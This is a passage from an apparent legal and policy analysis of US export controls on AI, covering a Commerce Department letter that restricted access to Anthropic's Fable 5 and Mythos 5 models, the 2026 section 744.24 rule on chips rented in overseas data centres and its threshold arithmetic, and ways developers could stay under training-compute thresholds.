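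| Customers in allied countries | Could often receive the weights without a licence | Licence required even for access |
| Time to comply | Four months | None |

### Military intelligence and every foreign person

Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22 of the EAR, the catch-all for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter posed a difficulty because it covered Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce also did not say which military-intelligence uses it was worried about.

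The government's best argument for a worldwide licence requirement is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account with a false name, an address in Toronto and a foreign payment card. If Anthropic can't tell this customer from a real Canadian, a requirement limited to ten or so countries would stop only people who were honest about who they were. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

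This argument is reasonable for anonymous customers, but much weaker for an engineer whom Anthropic has interviewed, hired and identified for the payroll, or for a bank that has signed a contract. The exemption of 26 June covered these cases, which suggests that the first letter could have too. There is also a problem of principle, because almost anything can be diverted through a third country. If that possibility alone justifies a worldwide licence requirement, the list of countries in section 744.22 does little to limit the government's power.

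Section 744.22 applies only to an "item", which in the EAR means a commodity, software or technology. Mayer Brown doubts that a model counts as technology, because the EAR define that term as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and Commerce did not say what that would be for a model. The definition does mention "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so the word was not written with today's AI models in mind. The weights themselves fit the definition more easily. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign person access to them would probably be a release of technology.

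Harvard Law Review also raises a possible defence for Anthropic, which is that the EAR excludes software that its owner has made widely available. If the alleged export is the weights, the exclusion probably does not apply, because Anthropic never published them. If it is access to the model, the exclusion is more likely to apply to Fable 5, which had been on public sale for three days, but would not apply to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

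### Interim controls on emerging technology

The other ground was section 4817 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Congress gave informing a person that an export needs a licence as an example of an interim control, so the statute allows Commerce to act by letter. The section is also not limited to military intelligence or to particular countries. In those respects it supports the June letter better than section 744.22 does.

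But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. That process involves several departments and a public comment period. Commerce had issued no rule applying the power to AI models, and does not appear to have put models like Fable 5 through the process before it sent the letter.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made this harder to defend when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had needed no interagency review. That is a good answer for a letter under section 744.22, but not for one under section 4817, where a technology comes under the power partly through the involvement of other departments. The government could reply that an interim control is meant for the period before that process is complete, but this reading seems strained because the text refers to technology already identified.

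### Is remote access an export?

Both grounds also require an export. When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay where they are, and the lawyer receives only a few paragraphs of text.

The EAR treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, this counts as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. A deemed export requires a "release", however, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A customer who types questions into Fable 5 does not see the model's weights or source code.

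BIS had also addressed cloud services directly in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as the customer received no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on these opinions widely, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS can change its interpretation of its own rules, but a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to tell the whole industry about the change.

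The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress on 30 June 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. It does not appear to have become law since. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. The bill is fair but not conclusive evidence of that, since legislators sometimes propose to spell out a power that an agency already has.

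The government would probably reply that access can convey the model's abilities even if the weights never move. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. A customer who distils Fable 5 gets something like part of the model, which is the sort of result export controls exist to prevent.

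Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the EAR do not count showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If showing object code doesn't release the source, even though laborious reconstruction is possible, it is hard to see why a chatbot's answers should release its weights because distillation is possible. The comparison seems right for the typical customer, who asks a few dozen questions a day and doesn't train a model. It is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions through false accounts, but a rule could target the laboratory and the false accounts.

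Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who called the letter a kill switch, has suggested another theory, which Harvard Law Review also discusses. A model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. If a model explained to a user in Iran how to harden maraging steel for a centrifuge rotor, its developer might well have exported technology. This theory avoids the question of release, because the user receives the answer. But it covers only answers that contain such information, and Commerce had written the letter about the models as a whole. The theory would not justify requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer's work on contract-drafting software.

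Commerce might have avoided the question of whether anything was exported by using section 744.6, which covers services that Americans provide to foreign military intelligence. A notice under that section, requiring a licence for services that might support Chinese or Russian military intelligence, would have had a firmer legal basis. It would also have been much narrower, and Anthropic would still have had trouble identifying the intelligence officer with the Toronto address.

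Other agencies' powers don't obviously fit better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency law behind them does not let the President restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### A customer's lawsuit

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order went beyond the 2018 statute. The argument about the statute is probably the best one available to it, because Congress has barred the usual challenge to an arbitrary agency decision in export control cases.

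Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. This argument seems weaker because the protection for such materials is in the emergency law, and Commerce relied on a different statute.

A court may never decide any of this. No ruling appears to have followed, and the government can argue that there is nothing left to cancel because it has lifted the restrictions. Legion could reasonably answer that Commerce might send another letter at any time and withdraw it before a judge can act. An 18-day order can do a business a lot of harm but leaves very little time for a lawsuit.

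### Was the letter justified?

Despite the legal doubts, the letter can be defended as a quick response. Fable 5 was already on sale. If officials believed that it could help foreign intelligence services break into computer systems, they had reason to act fast, and a new list entry would have taken months to agree. BIS's withdrawn replacement for the Diffusion Rule shows how easily such work stalls. The letter stopped access within hours, gave the two sides time to examine the safeguards, and left Anthropic's older models running.

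Kessler said that the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for such assessments. The department has not published the assessment, so outsiders cannot judge whether the risks were great enough to justify cutting off Legion and everyone else.

Anthropic called the order disproportionate, saying that the reported weakness was minor and that other models had it too. The company had a commercial interest in saying this, but testing could settle whether it was right. If it was, the letter did little for security, because an attacker could have used one of those other models instead. Anthropic also said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

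Secrecy was also harder to justify than usual, because there was no particular buyer to keep information from. Officials had reason to protect technical details of the weakness, but they could have done so while disclosing the legal grounds, which the public learned only when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

Just Security noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. There is no public proof of a link. A published threshold would have made the suspicion less likely, because it would have applied to every developer whose models exceeded it.

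The effects abroad may last longer than the restrictions did. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) observes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. It advises these countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge.

That hedge is improving. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by British and American government institutes of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. On a simulated corporate network, it completed a full attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers could have done less with them. But Washington can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded by sending a letter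 to an American company. If allies turn to such models because of the June episode, Washington will have less control over what they use.

### Bargaining over release

Anthropic was unlikely to get a licence by applying for one, because section 744.22 sets a presumption of denial. Instead, about two and a half weeks of negotiation ended the restrictions. The government could offer to lift an order that was costing the company a great deal, and could lift it in stages, starting with customers the government trusted.

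The letter also gave developers a reason to join a scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up the scheme, under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's approach.

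Another developer had already agreed to limit a release at the government's request. On 26 June it announced that it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step towards wider release. The developer may have had its own reasons for agreeing, but a competitor had just lost two products in one evening.

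This may do some good, since testing a model before release is better than a shutdown three days later, and Congress has not created a power to require such testing. But nobody outside the negotiations knows what a developer must do to satisfy the government, or whether the next developer will get the same terms. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on the release of advanced models, but said more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

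Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the trouble to export laws that were written for things that cross borders, whereas here the use of a capability crosses the border. Controlling use requires developers to monitor customers, judge their intentions and step in when they suspect misuse. This is the old complaint about catch-alls. However, an AI developer can see the questions its customers ask and cut off a customer at any time, while the Ohio steel distributor can't see what happens to its bars once they leave the warehouse.

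BIS could still go back to a list. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish an entry in 0Y521, a holding category for items the government wants to control before agreeing on a permanent entry. All developers would then at least know which technical features worried the government. But choosing those features would be difficult. Officials in June were concerned about what Fable 5 could do once somebody got around its safeguards, and the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of how well safeguards work. A test of hacking ability, with the safeguards on and off, would be a better measure. Its result could change whenever the developer updated the model or somebody found a new way around the safeguards, so BIS would have to keep repeating the test after publishing the entry.

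## Rented computing power: making AI training an end use

A Chinese AI company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still rent them. It signs a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, sends its training data over the internet, and downloads the finished weights a few months later. No chip crosses a border, and since 2009 BIS had treated this kind of remote use as outside export controls.

The rentals can be large. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post from a data-centre services company, reports that INF Tech, a Chinese firm, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) in Indonesia. It also reports that Tencent, one of China's biggest internet companies, secured the use of 15,000 through a Japanese provider, in contracts worth $1.2 billion. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers,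 according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which would be illegal, whereas renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia was usually legal.

### The 2024 proposal: reporting who trains what

The first American attempt to deal with rentals would have required reports rather than licences. In January 2024, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and tell the government when those customers trained certain large AI models. The proposal carried out a January 2021 presidential order about foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved on before investigators could trace them. It also carried out an October 2023 order that added AI training.

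A cloud company would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. For a corporate customer, it would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the business or exercised substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks. BIS left out national identity numbers because commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome. Some commenters on an earlier notice, which drew 21 comments, predicted that the rules would fail because competent hackers know how to get past identity checks.

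The duty to report depended on knowledge, which BIS defined much as it does in the EAR. A company would have had to report a transaction if it knew that the foreign customer could use it to train a large AI model that might help with hacking. BIS's definition of such a model had two parts:

- The model had to meet the technical conditions for a "dual-use foundation model", a term from the 2023 order, or have other "technical parameters of concern".
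- It had to have capabilities that could help with or automate hacking and related activities, such as finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up passwords, or spreading disinformation.

BIS put no number in the first part. The Commerce Secretary was to set the technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of training compute, and update them as the technology changed. The 2023 order had set an interim figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

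The second part would have excluded very little, because almost any good language model can write a convincing phishing email. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. Coverage would therefore have depended almost entirely on the number the Secretary chose.

Unlike a catch-all, the proposal would have given the government a record of who was training large models on American cloud services, whether or not anybody suspected them. A company that earned an exemption from the identity checks through good security practices would still have had to report training runs. But the proposal would have missed many of the rentals that later worried Washington. It covered American providers and their resellers, and BIS specified that an American provider's foreign subsidiary did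 not count as an American provider. Megaspeed, a Singapore company running its own chips in Malaysia, would have had nothing to report.

BIS does not appear to have put the proposal into force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the AI reports, but not the older order on identifying customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as unfinished in March 2025.

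### The May 2025 statement: training for a forbidden purpose

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how its existing catch-alls could apply to rented chips in the two-page *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). The statement created no new regulation. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence and WMD uses in Macau and the countries of Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. BIS described three activities that may need a licence if the company or person involved knows that the model will serve such a use or user.

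The first activity is exporting chips to a cloud provider. Suppose an American server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian data centre. The server maker may need a licence if it knows that the data centre will use the chips to train a model for a Beijing company, and that the model is for Chinese military intelligence. Before the statement, it could have argued that its customer was a Malaysian business with an ordinary commercial use for the chips. BIS now treats training the model as a use of the chips, so the model's purpose counts as a purpose of the export.

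The second activity involves chips that are already abroad. The EAR also control a "transfer (in-country)", which means a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If the Malaysian data centre bought its H100s for local banks and later assigns them to the Beijing company's military model, their end use has changed. The data centre may then need an American licence, even though it is a foreign company and the chips have not moved.

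The third is support by US persons, under the rule that covered the Ohio distributor's sales engineer. An American who works for the Malaysian data centre, or who advises the Beijing company on how to spread its training across 2,000 chips, may need a licence if the work "may assist" the training, even if the chips are Chinese. An American cloud company is also a US person, so this part applies to services from data centres inside the United States.

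The statement's wording is a little confusing. The introduction requires knowledge that the model will be used for WMD or military-intelligence purposes, but the description of each activity mentions only knowledge that the training is for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Read alone, those descriptions would cover any Chinese customer. The introduction's narrower reading is almost certainly right, because the underlying regulations require a forbidden use or user and a policy statement cannot widen them. Still, a cautious data centre might have turned away every Chinese customer, and BIS may not have objected.

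BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if they had broken no American rule. Listing is a more serious threat than a fine to a data centre that needs new American chips every few years, and BIS can list a company without proving what anyone knew.

The legal duty itself was hard to apply to AI training. A Chinese developer may not know while training a general-purpose model whether hospitals, banks or the army will buy it. The data centre's operator knows even less and, like the steel distributor, can go ahead if it sees only a one-in-five chance of a forbidden use.

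The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that withdrawing the Diffusion Rule before replacing it would leave no American export control on renting out computing power. That conclusion overlooks the catch-all controls, but it was nearly true for a Chinese customer with no visible military connection.

Supporters of tighter rules turned to Congress. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act as part of a larger package on China, but it stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised version in January 2026 (Wise, 2026), but the administration acted before the Senate did. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* told companies to expect more scrutiny of cloud contracts with foreign users. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief in favour of the bill, argued that export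 controls did not clearly cover rented chips, that BIS needed explicit authority over them, and that the Senate's text defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

### Section 744.24

Since 19 November 2026, section 744.24 of the EAR has required a licence for some chip exports because of who will rent the chips, whatever the renter plans to do with them. An exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips, or for servers that contain them, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that meets two conditions:

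- The data centre will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The amount it provides to them will exceed 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the TPP scores of the chips.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. The rule also covers data centres outside the countries of concern, so a site in Japan or Germany needs the same attention as one in Malaysia.

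BIS's text uses "SI" where other documents use "AI" because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Only the wording changed, so "advanced SI semiconductors" are the same chips as before, and the rule contains no test for superintelligence.

Knowledge is still part of the rule, but of different facts. Under the May 2025 statement, a server maker had to know what a model was for. Now it has to know where the data centre's customers have their headquarters and roughly how many chips they will use, which are ordinary business facts that appear in contracts and company registers. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to look into whether people in the countries of concern directly or indirectly own or control the customer.

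Because the rule is so simple, it covers many customers who are no danger to anyone. A Shanghai company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to search for new antibiotics would put its provider over the limit. BIS justified this by arguing that computing power on this scale can train and run models capable of supporting military and intelligence work. Under the older catch-alls, an argument about what a customer could do would not have been enough. BIS reasoned similarly in 2022, when it said that China's merging of civilian and military industry made forbidden uses too hard for sellers to recognise.

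| | Proposal of January 2024 | Statement of May 2025 | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Exporters, holders of chips, US persons | Exporters and holders of chips |
| What they must know | A foreign customer could train a large model with hacking abilities | The model will serve a WMD or military-intelligence end | A data centre will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than the threshold |
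| Numerical threshold | Left to the Commerce Secretary | None | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| What follows | A report | A licence requirement | A licence requirement |
| Status | Not adopted | Guidance on existing rules | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Two provisions stop companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting up their computing power or by delaying. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers" as well as to single sites. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore cannot count them separately if one Chinese customer can use both sites as a single system.

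The other provision covers later changes of use. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 5,000 H100s for carmakers, loses some of that business in 2027, and offers 1,000 of the chips to a company from Shenzhen. Although the original purchase was lawful, the data centre needs a licence first, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American exporter.

The rule also removes an exemption that foreign manufacturers often use. The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if American content makes up only a small part of its value. Section 744.24 has no such minimum, so a foreign server that contains a covered American chip is still subject to the rule.

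BIS is less clear about how to count chips when a data centre has several Chinese customers. It describes the recipient as "an entity" in one passage and as "companies" in another. If each customer has its own allowance, ten Chinese start-ups can rent 100 H100s each without a licence. If the customers' chips are added together, the same ten put the data centre over the limit. The second reading seems more likely, because the first would let one company avoid the limit by renting through ten subsidiaries. But the second is harder to comply with for an operator that takes on small customers one at a time.

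### What 12 million buys

The threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit comes to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

By Nvidia's published speeds, a Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them would reach the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 about 45 times.

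How much training could a customer do just under the limit? Because TPP includes the bit length, dividing by 16 gives the speed on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. That is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, operations a second. No training run reaches the full rated speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40% utilisation, which is a reasonable figure for a large run, the total over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) is

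$$7.5 \times 10^{17} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}$$

With 8-bit numbers, the same chips can do up to twice as many operations.

| | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | About 13 months | About 6 months |
| Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> | About 10.5 years | About 5 years |

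The EU's AI law uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Diffusion Rule used 10<sup>26</sup>. A customer just under the limit in section 744.24 could pass the EU threshold in about a year but could not realistically reach the Diffusion Rule's. Doing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days at 16 bits would take about 33,000 H100s, or 43 times the limit. The limit is therefore much lower than it needs to be to prevent customers from training the very largest models.

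The threshold is a weaker barrier to training smaller models that are still good. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A customer with 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. V3 is two years old and well behind today's best models, but training methods keep improving, so the same 760 chips will produce a better model next year than they do now. Faster chips do not weaken the threshold in the same way, because BIS set it in TPP rather than in number of chips.

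The limit also applies to computing speed, whereas the thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> apply to total computation. A customer can therefore rent 760 H100s for four years without ever crossing the limit. Few developers would want to, because a model that takes four years to train is out of date by the time it is finished.

Splitting the work between unrelated data centres is a more practical way around the control, but training is much harder to split than running a finished model. A company that spread a training run over several sites would have to connect them, and the sites might then count as linked. However, the customer could make the connection itself over the internet, and each operator would have no idea that the others were involved. With a finished model, one site can answer half the users' questions without communicating with the other.

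The choice of TPP also affects companies that want to run models. The H20 has a TPP of only 2,368, so a data centre could provide more than 5,000 of them before reaching the limit. Those chips would do no more arithmetic than 760 H100s, but they have far more fast memory in total, which matters a great deal for answering users' questions. BIS said it was concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, and TPP is a poor measure of capacity for running them because it ignores memory.

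This is the second time that BIS has put a numerical threshold in an end-use rule for computers, after the supercomputer clause of 2022. The new threshold avoids two of that clause's faults. TPP measures the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers rely on, and the provision on linked data centres removes the advantage of putting the machines in different buildings. But a threshold brings back the weakness of control lists that catch-alls were meant to fix, because a customer who knows the number can stay below it, for example by ordering 750 chips.

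The older catch-alls still apply below the limit. A data centre that knows a customer with 50 chips is training a model for Chinese military intelligence may need a licence under section 744.22, even though section 744.24 does not apply.

### A licence for chips, not for access

Under section 744.24, the licence is for exporting or transferring chips, so the Chinese customer does not apply for one, and logging in from Shanghai is still not an export in itself. BIS thereby avoided the legal question that made its June letter to Anthropic so doubtful. Chips are plainly items under the EAR, sending them to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has attached conditions to the end use of exports since the 1990s. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud services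 but does not entirely overturn it.

This approach leaves out data centres in the United States. Chips that an American factory sells to a data centre in Virginia are not exported, and an in-country transfer under the EAR is one within a foreign country. BIS describes the restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. If a company from Shenzhen wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka, its provider needs a licence. The company could probably rent them in Virginia without a licence, unless the American provider knew of a military-intelligence or WMD purpose.

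This has some merit, because American investigators can get a court order for records much more easily in Virginia than in Johor, and the government can cut off a customer in Virginia if it has to. But those advantages depend on somebody noticing the customer. The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to identify the company and report certain training runs. Without it, the customer may go unnoticed. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap if it became law, because it would give BIS authority over the access itself.

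The same rule-making added a simpler control based on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have an elevated risk of diversion. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The new control settles the earlier dispute over whether an H200 for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence, since nearly every H200 for Malaysia now does.

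For those five countries, where the government trusts buyers least, the licensing office can ask about the data centre's customers before any chips leave. Elsewhere, including Japan, where Tencent reportedly rents Blackwell chips, the government relies on exporters to recognise from their own knowledge that section 744.24 applies.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. These systems use a lot of computing power, but BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption makes some sense. Without it, a computing provider might have needed a licence before a Chinese video app could use a local data centre to recommend videos to viewers in Jakarta.

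It also brings back the problem of determining purpose, which the threshold was supposed to avoid. An H100 that ranks videos in the afternoon can train a language model at night. A data centre operator can count the chips it has assigned to a customer, but it often cannot see what the customer runs on them, partly because customers insist on privacy. It may be able to infer something from electricity use and network traffic, but it will mostly have to rely on what the customer tells it, as the Ohio distributor did when the Dubai trading company wrote "industrial tooling".

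The distinction may also become harder to draw, because a company can build a recommender on top of a general language model that reads product descriptions and users' comments. The customer could truthfully say that it was training a recommender, even though the same model could do many other things.

### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to companies from D:5 countries or Macau have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that does not want to apply can presumably end the contract or reduce the customer's share to below the threshold. Public comments on the rule close on 19 January, so BIS would have only 29 days to raise the threshold in response before the licence deadline.

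An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual, perhaps because the legal basis for anything stronger is weak. If a data centre received its chips in 2025 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, there is no new export, and it is hard to identify a change of end use. BIS can still deny the data centre more chips, which may be a sufficient sanction for a business whose equipment loses much of its value within a few years.

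Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS made a series of "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave companies from these countries remote access. Operators signed long contracts when BIS's advisory opinions treated cloud computing as outside the EAR. If BIS now thinks some of those deployments needed a licence all along, they could face penalties for past access and have to apply for a licence for future access. They would have a good argument that they had relied on BIS's published advice. That argument would be weaker for anything after May 2025, when BIS issued its statement as an update to the earlier opinions, though even that statement applied only where there was a military-intelligence or WMD purpose.

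### Reactions and enforcement

Lawmakers who had wanted such a rule for years had described the problem much as BIS did. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the revised Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions. The supporters' best argument is that a company needs a licence to receive one H200 in Shanghai but can use 10,000 of them in Johor, a difference that is hard to defend.

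Industry groups and foreign governments had already resisted the bill, according to Carnegie, because it would give Washington sweeping new authority over a service that crosses borders. They have some of the same reasons to object to Section 744.24. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the size of the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from everyone else's. Separation would make compliance easier to prove but the data centre less efficient, since cloud computing is economical largely because customers share equipment.

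BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS's staff will have to answer companies' questions about what "linked" and "recommender" mean, although they did not choose those words. Days before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed.

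China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported. The threat deserves some attention because BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks as part of a trade truce. President Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement and expected to meet Xi Jinping there. Asked about Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Data-centre operators in Malaysia, for example, could reasonably wonder whether the rule will last until its February deadline.

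The Megaspeed case also suggests how fast enforcement works. By the government's account, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited its sites with the Singapore police. By November 2026 the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. The case had then lasted about two years, which is not very long for one that spans several countries but is longer than most training runs.

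In one respect, rentals should be easier to police than smuggled chips or steel bars. A data centre operator bills its customers every month and tracks how many chips each one uses, which gives inspectors a continuing record to examine. But many of these records are held abroad by foreign companies, so BIS is putting pressure on those countries' governments. It has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. Malaysia and Singapore have a lot to lose from either, so this pressure may well achieve more than additional inspectors would.

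The records are also of little use if the account holder is hiding the real customer. Suppose a company registered in Singapore last year rents 2,000 H100s in Johor, pays on time, and passes the computing power on to a laboratory in Hangzhou. The rule covers indirect access, so the data centre needs a licence if it knows about the laboratory. But if the Singapore company has a plausible website and local directors, the data centre knows no more about its real customer than the Ohio distributor would have known about a well-prepared buyer of steel.

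## Catch-alls for dangerous training in AI laws and proposed agreements

A data centre that counts its chips correctly still learns only how much computing power a customer uses. Thresholds on computing power, or on the total operations in a training run, assume that dangerous models need a great deal of computation. For a simple language model trained from scratch, developers estimate the total with

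$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model of 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A run of that size needs thousands of chips for months, so it is fairly hard to hide. But there are several ways to get a capable model without one.

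### Ways around a training threshold

The cheapest way to stay under a threshold for training computation is to start from a model that somebody else has paid to train. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as records of successful break-ins to computer networks. It may need less than a thousandth of the original computation. A rule can add the earlier training to the total, but its drafters must then decide whether a start-up that downloads Llama has to count Meta's computation as well as its own.

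Distillation from a stronger model can take even less compute. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), fine-tuned an open-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on some competition mathematics. Sixteen H100s can do at most about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in that time at 16-bit precision, one 400,000th of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Including Alibaba's original training, the total is roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still below the threshold.

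The same experiment moved some computation from training to the time of use. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait", which sometimes led the model to correct a mistake. Training thresholds don't count these operations, or those used when someone has a model attempt a task 1,000 times and keeps the best attempt. That method works well when success is easy to check, as it is when breaking into a server.

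Developers can also enlarge an existing model. In 2023 the South Korean company Upstage built its SOLAR model by joining two overlapping copies of a 32-layer model into one with 48 layers, and then training it further. A rule that counts only the further training would greatly understate the compute used to make the larger model.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>25</sup> in about 27 months.

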